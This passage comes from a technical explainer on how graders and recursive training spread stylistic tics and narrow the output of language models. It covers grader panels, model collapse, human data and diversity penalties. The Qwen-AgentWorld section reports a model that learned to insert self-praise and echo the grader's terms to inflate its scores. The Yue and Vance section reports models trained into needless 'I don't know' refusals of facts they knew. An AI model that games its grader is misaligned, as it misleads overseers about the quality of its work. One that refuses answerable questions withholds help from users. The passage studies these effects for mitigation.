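With five such graders, the figure is 0.59. Voting cancels some of the graders' random errors, so their shared preference has more effect on the result. With three graders, the tic reaches 32% after ten rounds, compared with 23% with one. This calculation assumes that the graders' random errors are independent, and the increase is smaller if they are correlated.

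Excluding graders from a model's own family is easier in training than on a leaderboard. A leaderboard compares models from many vendors and needs a different panel of graders for each. In training, the candidate responses usually all come from one model, so the developer only has to choose the panel once.

### Relatives under other brands

Excluding graders by vendor works only if you can tell from vendors' names which models are related. According to Apartsin and Aperstein's summary of *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025), graders inflate scores if they are the same model as the one that generated the data, share a lineage with it, or belong to the same vendor's family. The pairings below apply these categories to models discussed earlier.

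| Relationship | Possible pairing | Would a vendor rule exclude the grader? |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | DeepSeek-V3 grades its own answers | Yes |
| Lineage through weights | A Qwen model grades Thomson, which Thomson Reuters built from Qwen | No |
| Lineage through data | QwQ-32B grades an Olmo 3 Think model, which trained on QwQ-32B's answers | No |
| Same vendor's family | GPT-4o-mini grades GPT-3.5-Turbo | Yes |

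Models with no known connection can also write alike. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared models from many companies. According to The Decoder's *Study warns AI could homogenize human creativity*, the researchers asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Two groups of answers dominated, one calling time a river and the other a weaver. When asked to describe iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our", and their responses were 81% similar on average. The causes are unknown, but the researchers suggest shared data pipelines, synthetic text in the training data and similar alignment methods.

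Sun and colleagues' classifier could still tell these models apart by their writing, and similar writing doesn't prove similar grading. But if graders favor text with low perplexity, as Wataoka and colleagues' results suggest, a stock phrase that two models both write often will tend to get high scores from both.

### A blind spot shared by five graders

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) tested what models learn from a grader and apply to new questions. The models answered short factual questions, so most of the results don't concern style, but they show how an error shared by several graders can survive a majority vote and change the trained model.

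The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to answer a question or say "I don't know". An answer got a reward of 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if not, and "I don't know" got 0.5. The main graders, four open models of similar size from different developers, didn't see the correct answers. At its normal setting, the Qwen grader accepted so many wrong answers that the models hardly learned to abstain. So the researchers also tested stricter grading, including a setting in which each grader accepted only about 35% of the untrained model's answers.

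A separate test asked for the capitals of 187 former states, such as Yugoslavia and the Ottoman Empire, all of which Llama knew before training. After training with any one of the four strict graders, it said "I don't know" to between 89% and 98% of these questions, but to only 1% to 6% of those about present-day countries. Llama still knew most of the answers, because when the researchers blocked "I don't know", it named the right capital for 95% of the former states it had declined to answer about.

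The graders' errors overlapped more than chance would predict. On the question set that contained the capitals, when one strict grader rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 76% to 88% of cases. Independent graders with the same rejection rates would have done so in about 45% of cases for Qwen's answers and 63% for Llama's. The models' own uncertainty about the answers didn't explain the overlap either.

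Yue and Vance then trained both models on the majority vote of five graders, again accepting 35% of answers. Each model's training data included 12 questions about the capitals of former states that it had answered correctly. The vote rejected 11 of Qwen's correct answers and 10 of Llama's. After training, Qwen refused to answer 85% of the questions about former-state capitals it had known, and Llama refused 95%. Yet the vote was better overall than the individual graders at separating right answers from wrong ones, so an auditor who checked only its average accuracy would have missed the problem.

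Strictness explains part of this loss. The researchers also trained models with an answer key that rejected some correct answers at random. When these models abstained about as often as those trained by single strict graders, Qwen refused 19% of the former-state capitals and Llama 50%. A more accurate panel can also be less strict. A less strict vote would have rejected only two of Qwen's 12 answers and four of Llama's, but the researchers did not train models with it.

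A few verdicts were enough to create the blind spot. In a more lenient setting, the researchers changed only the grader's verdicts on the 12 answers about former states, out of 750 training questions. In the separate test, Llama refused 5% of the questions about former states' capitals when the grader had accepted all 12 answers, and 90% when it had rejected them all.

Training could also turn a moderate difference in the grader's verdicts into something close to a rule in Llama's behavior. The strict OLMo grader rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day countries. After training with this grader, Llama refused 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day countries.

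The result most relevant to style is that when a grader rewarded long answers even if they were wrong, the model gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. About 67% of the effect on the training questions carried over to new ones, compared with only about 9% when a grader rewarded a particular wrong answer. A model can use a long sentence to answer almost any question, while a specific wrong answer fits only one. In an extreme case, a small Granite model trained without a penalty for drifting answered 590 of 718 new questions with the same invented sentence, which its grader had rewarded.

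It is unknown whether shared blind spots spread in open-ended writing. Yue and Vance looked for them in graders' verdicts on open-ended requests. The wrong rejections were not concentrated in particular categories, so Yue and Vance did not train models on that task.

Two other graders, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and a Qwen grader that could see the correct answer, caused no loss of capitals. Both worked well at their normal settings, so they didn't need to be strict. When the researchers did make the Qwen grader strict, it caused losses too. For a factual task, one strong grader or access to the answers can help more than several weaker graders from different model families. Style has no answer key, so only the stronger grader is an option there.

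A form of self-grading also did better than the strict outside graders. The researchers sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained model and treated the most common one as correct if at least 20 samples agreed. Qwen then refused only 9% of the questions about former-state capitals, and Llama refused 11%. But this method would be poor for grading style because it rewards a model for its most typical answer.

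### Alternating between conflicting preferences

Instead of looking for graders without biases, a developer could combine graders whose biases conflict. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, analyze a pipeline that uses one reward, r₁, for a share *α* of its selections and another, r₂, for the rest. With a very large pool of candidates, the next model gives answer *x* the probability

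p′(x) = p(x) × [α e^r₁(x) / E(e^r₁) + (1 − α) e^r₂(x) / E(e^r₂)]

where E is the average over the current model's answers. With only one reward, this is the process that Ferbach and colleagues showed would eliminate all but the highest-scoring outputs.

Suppose that r₁ favors short answers and r₂ favors long ones. Falahati and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, both kinds survive. The share of short answers eventually stays between

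(α − κ₁)/(1 − κ₁) and α/(1 − κ₂)

The "leakage" of the first reward, κ₁, is an upper limit on how much that reward boosts long answers relative to short ones. κ₂ is the upper limit on how much the second reward boosts short answers relative to long ones. If the pipeline uses each reward half the time and both leakages are 0.1, between 44% and 56% of answers are short. As leakage approaches zero, the share of short answers approaches α. In an idealized version of that case, the outcome is also a weighted Nash bargaining solution, a standard game theory model of a fair compromise.

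The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The next model copies the selected data exactly.
- The starting model already writes both kinds of answer.
- No answer is close to ideal under both rewards.
- All answers outside the two favored groups become rarer in every round.

The last assumption rules out a compromise that does fairly well under both rewards, such as a medium-length answer. When Falahati and colleagues moved the two ideals close together in a simulation, the model collapsed toward a compromise.

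The guarantee also requires strong preferences. With an even split, leakage must be below 0.5, so each reward must favor its own group by more than log 2, or about 0.69. The mild preference in earlier examples, with q = 0.55, corresponds to a bonus of only 0.2. Mild preferences can still balance each other if the developer uses them about equally often. In the simplest case, with two kinds of answer and equally strong opposing preferences, the formula for p′ implies that both kinds survive if α is between 1 − q and q, or between 45% and 55% for q = 0.55.

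If the model writes only two candidates per prompt, even this protection disappears, because the selection advantages average out. If one grader picks the disclaimer 55% of the time and the other picks it 45% of the time, the average is 50%, so the disclaimer's frequency changes only by chance. If the second grader picks it 46% of the time, the average is 50.5% and the disclaimer eventually takes over. If both graders favor the disclaimer, alternating between them doesn't prevent its growth.

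Experiments support the general idea but also show that the balance fails easily. Falahati and colleagues retrained an image generator on CIFAR-10 for 25 rounds, rewarding particular classes. With a single reward, the final entropy across classes was equivalent to having one class. Alternating evenly between two rewards left the equivalent of three equally common classes, and alternating among five left the equivalent of 5.4. But with a 30–70 split between two rewards, the entropy was 0.04, so nearly all the images belonged to one class. The entropy would have been 0.61 if the images had been split 30–70 between two classes.

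In a test with text, the researchers trained a small GPT-2-style model for 20 rounds with rewards for two target lengths. The lengths of the generated texts stayed more varied when the targets were farther apart. Length is a real feature of style, but the rewards came from a word count instead of a model's judgment. The pipeline also kept adding new texts to its existing pool, which could have helped preserve variety. A model that switches between very short and very long answers may still not give a particular user the length they want.

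### Selecting the graders

A developer should first drop any grader that can't recognize a clearly better answer, and then measure how often the remaining ones make the same mistakes. If *k* graders have errors of equal size with an average correlation of *ρ*, their average is as precise as that of

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent graders. Five graders whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are worth only 1.7 independent ones. Measuring errors requires human ratings, because disagreement alone could mean that one grader is erratic.

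The developer should measure style separately, since graders can make different factual mistakes and still reward the same phrasing. The developer can use the script-edited answers from the disclaimer test to measure q for each grader. Two graders with values of 0.53 and 0.43 would average 0.48, the same as people in that example, while two graders at 0.53 would still average 0.53, no better than one alone.

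The developer should record whose weights each grader and the model in training started from, which models wrote their fine-tuning data, and which models' verdicts trained them. Companies often don't disclose this information. If it is unknown for a grader, a different brand name is weak evidence of independence, and the measured values of q should count for more.

Panels are cheap compared with human ratings. At Lambert's figure of less than a cent per model judgment, five graders could judge 100,000 pairs for under $5,000, compared with under $1,000 for a single grader. The four extra graders are worth the added cost only if they correct errors that the first one makes.

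Checking the panel against people costs about as much as running it. Distinguishing a panel's selection advantage of 0.51 from people's 0.48 would take roughly 2,200 human comparisons in which only one answer has the tic. At a dollar or more each, these would cost at least $2,200. The developer should report the results separately for each tic and type of task.

Yue and Vance recommend a similar check before training, which is to count how often a grader rejects answers the untrained model gives consistently, for each kind of question. With strict graders, these counts predicted fairly well which kinds of question Llama would later refuse, with a rank correlation of 0.65. With more lenient graders, the correlation was only 0.14. A developer should therefore compare the graders with people again on the trained model's answers. If every available panel favors a tic more than people do, changing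 graders won't be enough to stop it from spreading.

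## Anchoring the loop with human data and other pipeline changes

If every available grader favors a tic more than people do, a developer can add human-written text to the training set, which shows the model other ways to write, or use human ratings to change which of the model's own answers it trains on. Neither can fully replace the other. A biased grader can keep selecting the disclaimer however much human text the pipeline contains, and a pipeline with only human raters may still train the model entirely on model-written text.

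### Keeping old text or replacing it

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* compared two ways of building each round's training set. The researchers pretrained small GPT-2 and Llama 2 models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new dataset of the same size. The next model started from fresh weights and trained either on the new dataset alone ("replace") or on the original stories plus everything written since ("accumulate"). Successive models predicted the original kind of story less and less well when the data were replaced, but did as well as before or slightly better when the data accumulated.

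The larger dataset doesn't explain the difference, because the models still got worse, though more slowly, when the researchers replaced the data but let the synthetic set grow to the same size. The paper's theory, which covers simple linear models, shows why. With replacement at a fixed size, every round adds the same amount of error, so the total after *n* rounds is proportional to *n*. With replacement by ever larger synthetic sets, round *i* adds an amount proportional to 1/i, and the total grows like log *n*. With accumulation, round *i* adds an amount proportional to 1/i², so the total is proportional to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which stays below 1.65 however many rounds there are.

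These experiments had no grader, but the earlier recursion can be adapted to include one. Suppose each round adds as much selected text as the original dataset held, and the next model copies the whole pool. The text from round *n* is then only 1/(n + 1) of the pool, and the tic's rate becomes

p′ = p + (2q − 1)p(1 − p)/(n + 1)

With q = 0.55, a tic that starts at 10% reaches 12% after ten rounds, compared with 23% under replacement. With q = 0.7, it reaches 19% instead of 85%. The tic never stops growing, but each round adds less. The growth does not slow this way if the developer trains only on the latest round's data.

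GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so the experiment shows that keeping old data stabilizes a loop even when humans didn't write that data. But if the original dataset already contains the tic, accumulation preserves it.

A model can also avoid collapse and still lose variety. When the same researchers trained image generators on photographs of faces, accumulation slowed the decline but didn't stop it. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but glasses and accessories seemed to disappear. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) makes the related point that a model can lose much, but not all, of its coverage of rare content, and tries to forecast that partial loss. An unusual style is rare content in this sense.

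*Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025), citing work by Kazdan and colleagues, also objects that accumulation adds so much synthetic data that the final model is worse than one trained on the real data alone. *Who's afraid of synthetic data?*, a discussion of synthetic medical data, recommends limiting the ratio of synthetic to real data in advance and keeping a set of real examples out of training entirely. An auditor could use that set as a fixed baseline for style.

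### How much human text a loop needs

Accumulation lowers the share of human data over time. If every round adds a dataset as large as the original, the original makes up 10% of the pool after nine rounds. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) therefore distinguishes between keeping historical data and adding new real data in every round. Adding new real data can hold the human share steady.

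Estimates of how much outside data is needed to prevent model collapse vary widely. King's College London announced in *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) that as little as one data point from the outside world could be enough. According to *AI is destroying itself with 'data cannibalism'*, in Tom's Guide, the result applies to a class of statistical models simpler than chatbots. Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026) argue in *Preventing Model Collapse* that more is needed than earlier theory implied.

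The two claims use different standards. One outside example may be enough to stop a simple model from degenerating completely, but it would hardly change how often a language model uses a phrase. Marchi and colleagues ask for more, namely that the model stay close to a particular mix of outputs. In their model, developers add human and synthetic text in the ratio μ to 1 and sample the synthetic text at temperature T. For a style with a share *a* of human text and *p* of the model's text, their equation, leaving out training error, reduces to

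rate of change of *p* = τ(p) − p + μ(a − p)

where τ(p) = p^(1/T) / [p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T)] is the style's share after sampling. Suppose the style makes up 10% of human text and the temperature, applied here to whole answers instead of tokens, is 0.7. If a fifth of the new text is human, the style settles at about 2.4% of the model's output. If half is human, it settles at about 6%. Human text keeps the style from vanishing in both cases, but low-temperature sampling still makes it much rarer than it is among people.

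The paper's main theorem is less useful for planning. At a temperature of 1 with no training error, it guarantees stability for this style only with more than 200 human texts per synthetic text. But under those conditions τ(p) equals *p*, so in the equation any positive amount of human text returns the style to 10%. The theorem gives a sufficient amount of human text, not the minimum described in the abstract.

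Experiments don't give a universal figure either. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) and *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) both summarize earlier work, mostly on image generators, in which loops stayed stable if the human share was high enough. In *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) pretrained language models on different mixtures of human and synthetic text and found that performance fell as the synthetic share rose. None of these studies measured a tic under selection, so the earlier anchor calculation with a measured q is a better guide.

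Developers also need to know which text humans wrote. *Learning by Surprise* (2024) presents a method that doesn't require this, and reports results at least as good as baselines that use human data. As the title suggests, the method relies on how surprising a text is to the model. This is the opposite of the preference for low perplexity that Wataoka and colleagues found in graders. Nonsense is also surprising, so a developer who selected for surprise would also need to check quality.

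### Human writing is converging too

Recent human text may be a weaker anchor than it looks, because many people now edit their writing with language models. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro polish 1,000 Reddit posts and 1,000 research abstracts from before ChatGPT's release. The meaning barely changed by their embedding measure, but the texts became more alike in complexity, with the variance of a writing-complexity score falling by 21% to 50% across datasets and models.

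The variance did not fall in every combination. It rose from 0.0090 to 0.0111 when the researchers asked Llama 3 to correct syntax and grammar in the abstracts. The score also measures complexity rather than phrasing, so two texts could have equal scores and share no stock phrases.

The 21–50% range comes from this rewriting experiment and doesn't describe how much human writing has changed. In a separate study of about 778,000 stories, local news articles and abstracts, Sourati and colleagues found that variance declined in all three after ChatGPT's release, although in abstracts it was already declining. Estimated AI use helped predict later changes in variance for the stories and abstracts, but not significantly for the news articles. The evidence that AI caused the real-world decline is therefore weaker than the evidence that AI rewriting can cause one.

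Edited text is harder for a training pipeline to handle than text a model wrote from scratch. Binoculars, the detector in this study, gives less clear results on texts that combine human and model writing, so a filter could let through human drafts with a model's phrasing. In the earlier anchor calculation, with a 20% anchor and q = 0.55, doubling the tic's rate in the anchor from 10% to 20% would make the tic settle at 28% instead of 15%.

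Text from before late 2022 avoids the problem, as it does for overuse ratios. It costs little to reuse but lacks recent facts. A developer could use older text as the anchor for style and newer text for information, then count the suspected tics in both.

### Human ratings can narrow style as well

Human ratings affect only which of the model's candidates are selected. In the earlier disclaimer example, replacing the model's grading with human grading lowered the disclaimer's selection advantage from 0.56 to 0.48, which would make the disclaimer slowly disappear. But people have stylistic preferences too, and *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) reports that human raters favor familiar text.

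This preference can narrow style even when no model grades anything. Suppose raters add a bonus of α log π₀(y) to answer *y*, where π₀ is the starting model's probability of writing it, used here as a measure of familiarity. Ideal preference training with a drift penalty of weight β then gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × e^(quality/β)

If two answers are equally good, only the first factor distinguishes them. When α equals β, this factor squares their probabilities, so odds of 9 to 1 become 81 to 1. An opening that the model used in 90% of answers would then appear in nearly 99%. Actual training doesn't fully reach this ideal, but it shifts the odds in the same direction.

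Human raters are therefore better at suppressing a model's peculiar phrases than at preserving unusual but good writing. They would tend to reject "Directory Wedding Simple Instructions" and accept "In addition to being". Telling raters to judge only accuracy or usefulness might reduce the bias, although a familiar answer may also seem clearer to them.

Mixing in a few human labels has only a small effect. If people judge a share *f* of the pairs in the disclaimer example, the combined advantage is 0.56 − 0.08*f*, so people would have to judge three quarters of the pairs to bring it down to 0.50. Doing this for a set of 100,000 pairs would cost at least $75,000 at Lambert's price of a dollar or more per judgment.

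A cheaper option is to use people to measure the grader's bias and subtract it. The disclaimer raised the log-odds of winning by 0.25 when the model graded its own answers and lowered them by 0.08 when people graded them. If the grader's scores are on the Bradley-Terry scale, a developer could subtract the difference, 0.33, from the score of every answer that contains the disclaimer. This method resembles the style correction that Li and colleagues applied to Arena votes. It works only for traits a program can detect, and the model may learn a variant that escapes the penalty.

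### Training text from several models

A developer who can't afford much human text might train on answers from several models, so that no single model's style dominates. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, tested this with Dolly, a set of about 15,000 prompts with human-written answers. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B on the human answers, answers from one Llama model, or answers from four models of different families.

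They then measured self-preference by having each fine-tuned model compare news summaries. A score of zero means the model rated summaries from its own family no higher than the others.

| Fine-tuning data | 8B grader | 70B grader |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.258 | 0.238 |
| One Llama model | 0.193 | 0.122 to 0.179 |
| Four models | 0.159 | 0.115 to 0.126 |
| Human answers | −0.013 | 0.060 |

The ranges cover source models of different sizes. Human text had the largest effect, so adding it can change a model's grading as well as its writing. Using four models instead of one produced a much smaller gain.

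The 8B grader may have scored near zero as much because it became worse at judging summaries as because it became less biased. After training on human answers, it chose each source's summaries almost exactly half the time, and the study doesn't test whether it could still recognize the better summary.

The evidence on variety is mixed too. The original 8B model's average perplexity was 1.30 on its own answers, 1.26 on answers from the version trained on one Llama model, 1.38 on answers from the version trained on four models, and 2.68 on answers from the version trained on human text. Schaffelder and Gatt interpret higher perplexity as a broader range of output, but text in Qwen's style would also raise Llama's perplexity, even if every answer sounded alike. Their finding that training on several models helped maintain lexical diversity is more direct evidence, though semantic diversity changed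 less.

Human answers had an average length of 78.5, compared with 243.2 for the models' answers, and models trained on the human answers gave lower-quality responses to harmful prompts. Both human and synthetic data weakened the models' safeguards. Using several large source models increased the 70B model's share of answers that were both harmful and well written, but using several small ones could reduce the risk. Developers should therefore repeat safety tests after changing the data mix.

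The experiment covered one round of SFT without selection, so it doesn't show what several sources would do in a loop. Combining sources won't dilute a stock phrase that they share, as when different models described time as a river.

### Preserving ideas with annotations

Supervised fine-tuning can narrow a model's ideas because its examples cover fewer topics and situations than the pretraining data. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) measured this by having Llama and Qwen models write stories. The stories became more varied with model size among base models, but less varied among instruction-tuned models. In the researchers' own training runs, variety also fell as the models fitted the fine-tuning data more closely.

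Their remedy, annotation-anchored training, separates the choice of what to write from the writing itself:

1. During pretraining, each document follows a short description of its topic, domain, actions and characters. The model learns to produce the description and then the document.
2. During fine-tuning, each answer has a description too, but the developers exclude the description from the loss. The model learns how to answer given a description, without directly learning the narrow range of descriptions in the fine-tuning data.
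3. In use, the model writes its own description before it answers.

Suppose 5% of pretraining stories take place at sea but none of the fine-tuning stories do. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches the model to avoid that setting. With annotations, the model can still set 5% of its stories at sea and write them in the style it learned from fine-tuning.

On the story task, the method closed roughly 85% of the gap in semantic diversity between a 2.5-billion-parameter model and its base model. Springer and colleagues report that it lost up to six times less diversity than ordinary fine-tuning did. A language model assigned the labels used in the story measurements, including location, genre and the main character's name.

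The method is much less suited to removing a verbal tic such as the disclaimer, because it deliberately lets fine-tuning change how the model expresses an idea. Descriptions that included tone or sentence structure might preserve some stylistic variety, but that would need a separate test. Annotating pretraining documents and training on them is also expensive, and teams that start from another company's finished model can't easily add this step.

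### Diversity rewards and drift penalties

A diversity reward gives an answer extra credit for differing from the model's other answers. This can stop one style from taking over, but it can also promote a new tic. Suppose the grader gives the disclaimer a bonus δ, and the developer subtracts *c* times the share of answers of the same kind. The disclaimer's total advantage is

δ + c(1 − 2p)

With δ = 0.2 and c = 1, a disclaimer in 10% of answers has an advantage of 1.0, which corresponds to a q of 0.73 instead of 0.55. The reward for variety favors the disclaimer because it is rare, so the disclaimer spreads faster. The advantage reaches zero only when the disclaimer appears in 60% of answers.

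Models can also score well on a diversity measure without writing better or more varied prose, as happened when Kong and colleagues trained models to move away from earlier messages. A safer design would reward diversity only among answers that pass a quality check, and would leave known tics out of the measure. People would still need to check the results, since the quality grader may have the same preferences as before.

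The effect of a drift penalty over several rounds depends heavily on the reference model. With the same δ and a penalty weight of 0.5, one ideal run raises the disclaimer rate from 10% to about 14%. Five runs raise it to 45% if each measures drift from the previous round's model, but it stays near 14% if every run measures drift from the initial model and the grader's preference doesn't change.

Developers often use such penalties already, so changing the reference takes little extra work. But the penalty also limits useful changes. Springer and colleagues note that it doesn't separate the properties worth preserving from the rest. It also can't remove a tic that the initial model already has.

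### Checkable rewards and self-praise

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that learned to use phrases that raised its grader's scores. Its developers trained models to predict a computer environment's response to an action, such as the text a terminal would display after a command. A language model graded each prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality. The model being trained began adding praise to its predictions, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", and repeating key terms from the grader's instructions.

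This is not self-preference, because the grader was responding to praise in the text and not to its authorship. But it is a clear example of a stylistic habit that grew because it earned reward. The developers responded in three ways:

- For some of the data, a program checked the prediction and gave a reward of 0 or 25. The developers combined the grader's rewards and the program's at a ratio of 9 to 1.
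- The grader's instructions separated predictable content, which had to match the true output exactly, from content that could reasonably vary. Praise in a predictable part earned nothing.
- A program extracted the final prediction, so the grader never saw the model's reasoning or any praise in it.

A small share of checkable reward can have a large effect. The grader's total reward ranged from 5 to 25, so raising one of the five ratings by a point added 1. If the 9-to-1 ratio was used to weight the two rewards in a sum for each example, that point raised the sum by 0.9, while failing the program's check lowered it by 2.5. Praise that made a correct prediction fail would therefore have to raise the ratings by at least three points in total to increase the sum, while praise that the program didn't check would carry no penalty.

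The developers report that training was stable with this combination, but they give no measurement of how much self-praise remained or which change reduced it. They also tried two simpler rewards. In the first, the grader judged whether the new model's prediction or the initial model's was closer to the truth, which made training slow. In the second, the grader judged whether a prediction could have come from a real environment. This barely worked because the grader rejected too many good predictions.

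Most prose can't be graded by matching it to an exact answer, but developers can still use programs to check facts, length limits or required sections, and have the grader judge only the rest. They can also easily hide the model's reasoning from the grader on any task. Neither change prevents a grader from favoring a mannerism in the part it judges.

### Matching the change to the fault

The table pairs each fault with the change that acts on it most directly. An auditor should use the earlier control runs to confirm the fault before choosing a change.

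| Observed fault | Change | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The same odd phrase appears across unrelated prompts, even without a grader | Give each request its own random seed | Strong in Liu and Han's experiments with small models |
| A trait grows in repeated preference training | Restart each round from the initial model | Growth mostly disappeared in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, which used planted traits |
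| Rare content disappears over rounds | Keep the original data and add to it | Good for general prediction in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*; no grader or measure of style |
| The human text contains the tic | Use text from before late 2022 | Indirect, from the rewriting experiment by Sourati and colleagues |
| The model's own grading favors a tic more than unrelated graders do | Exclude related graders | Follows from the calculation; few direct tests |
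| All available graders favor a tic more than people do | Use human ratings, or subtract the measured bias | Calculation only; people also favor familiar text |
| People favor the tic too, but the developer doesn't want it | Train the model to avoid the phrase | Paech and colleagues removed most listed patterns, with some loss of quality |
| Training on one model's answers narrows wording | Use several models or human answers | One round of SFT by Schaffelder and Gatt; possible costs in safety and quality |
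| Fine-tuning narrows ideas | Train with annotations | Large gains reported by Springer and colleagues; little reason to expect an effect on tics |
| One style crowds out equally good ones | Reward diversity among good answers | Weak; the reward can promote new tics or poor writing |
| Style drifts further with each preference run | Penalize drift from the initial model | Supported by theory; also limits useful changes |
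| The model praises its own work to raise its score | Check what a program can check, and hide the reasoning from the grader | Reported in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, without separate measurements |
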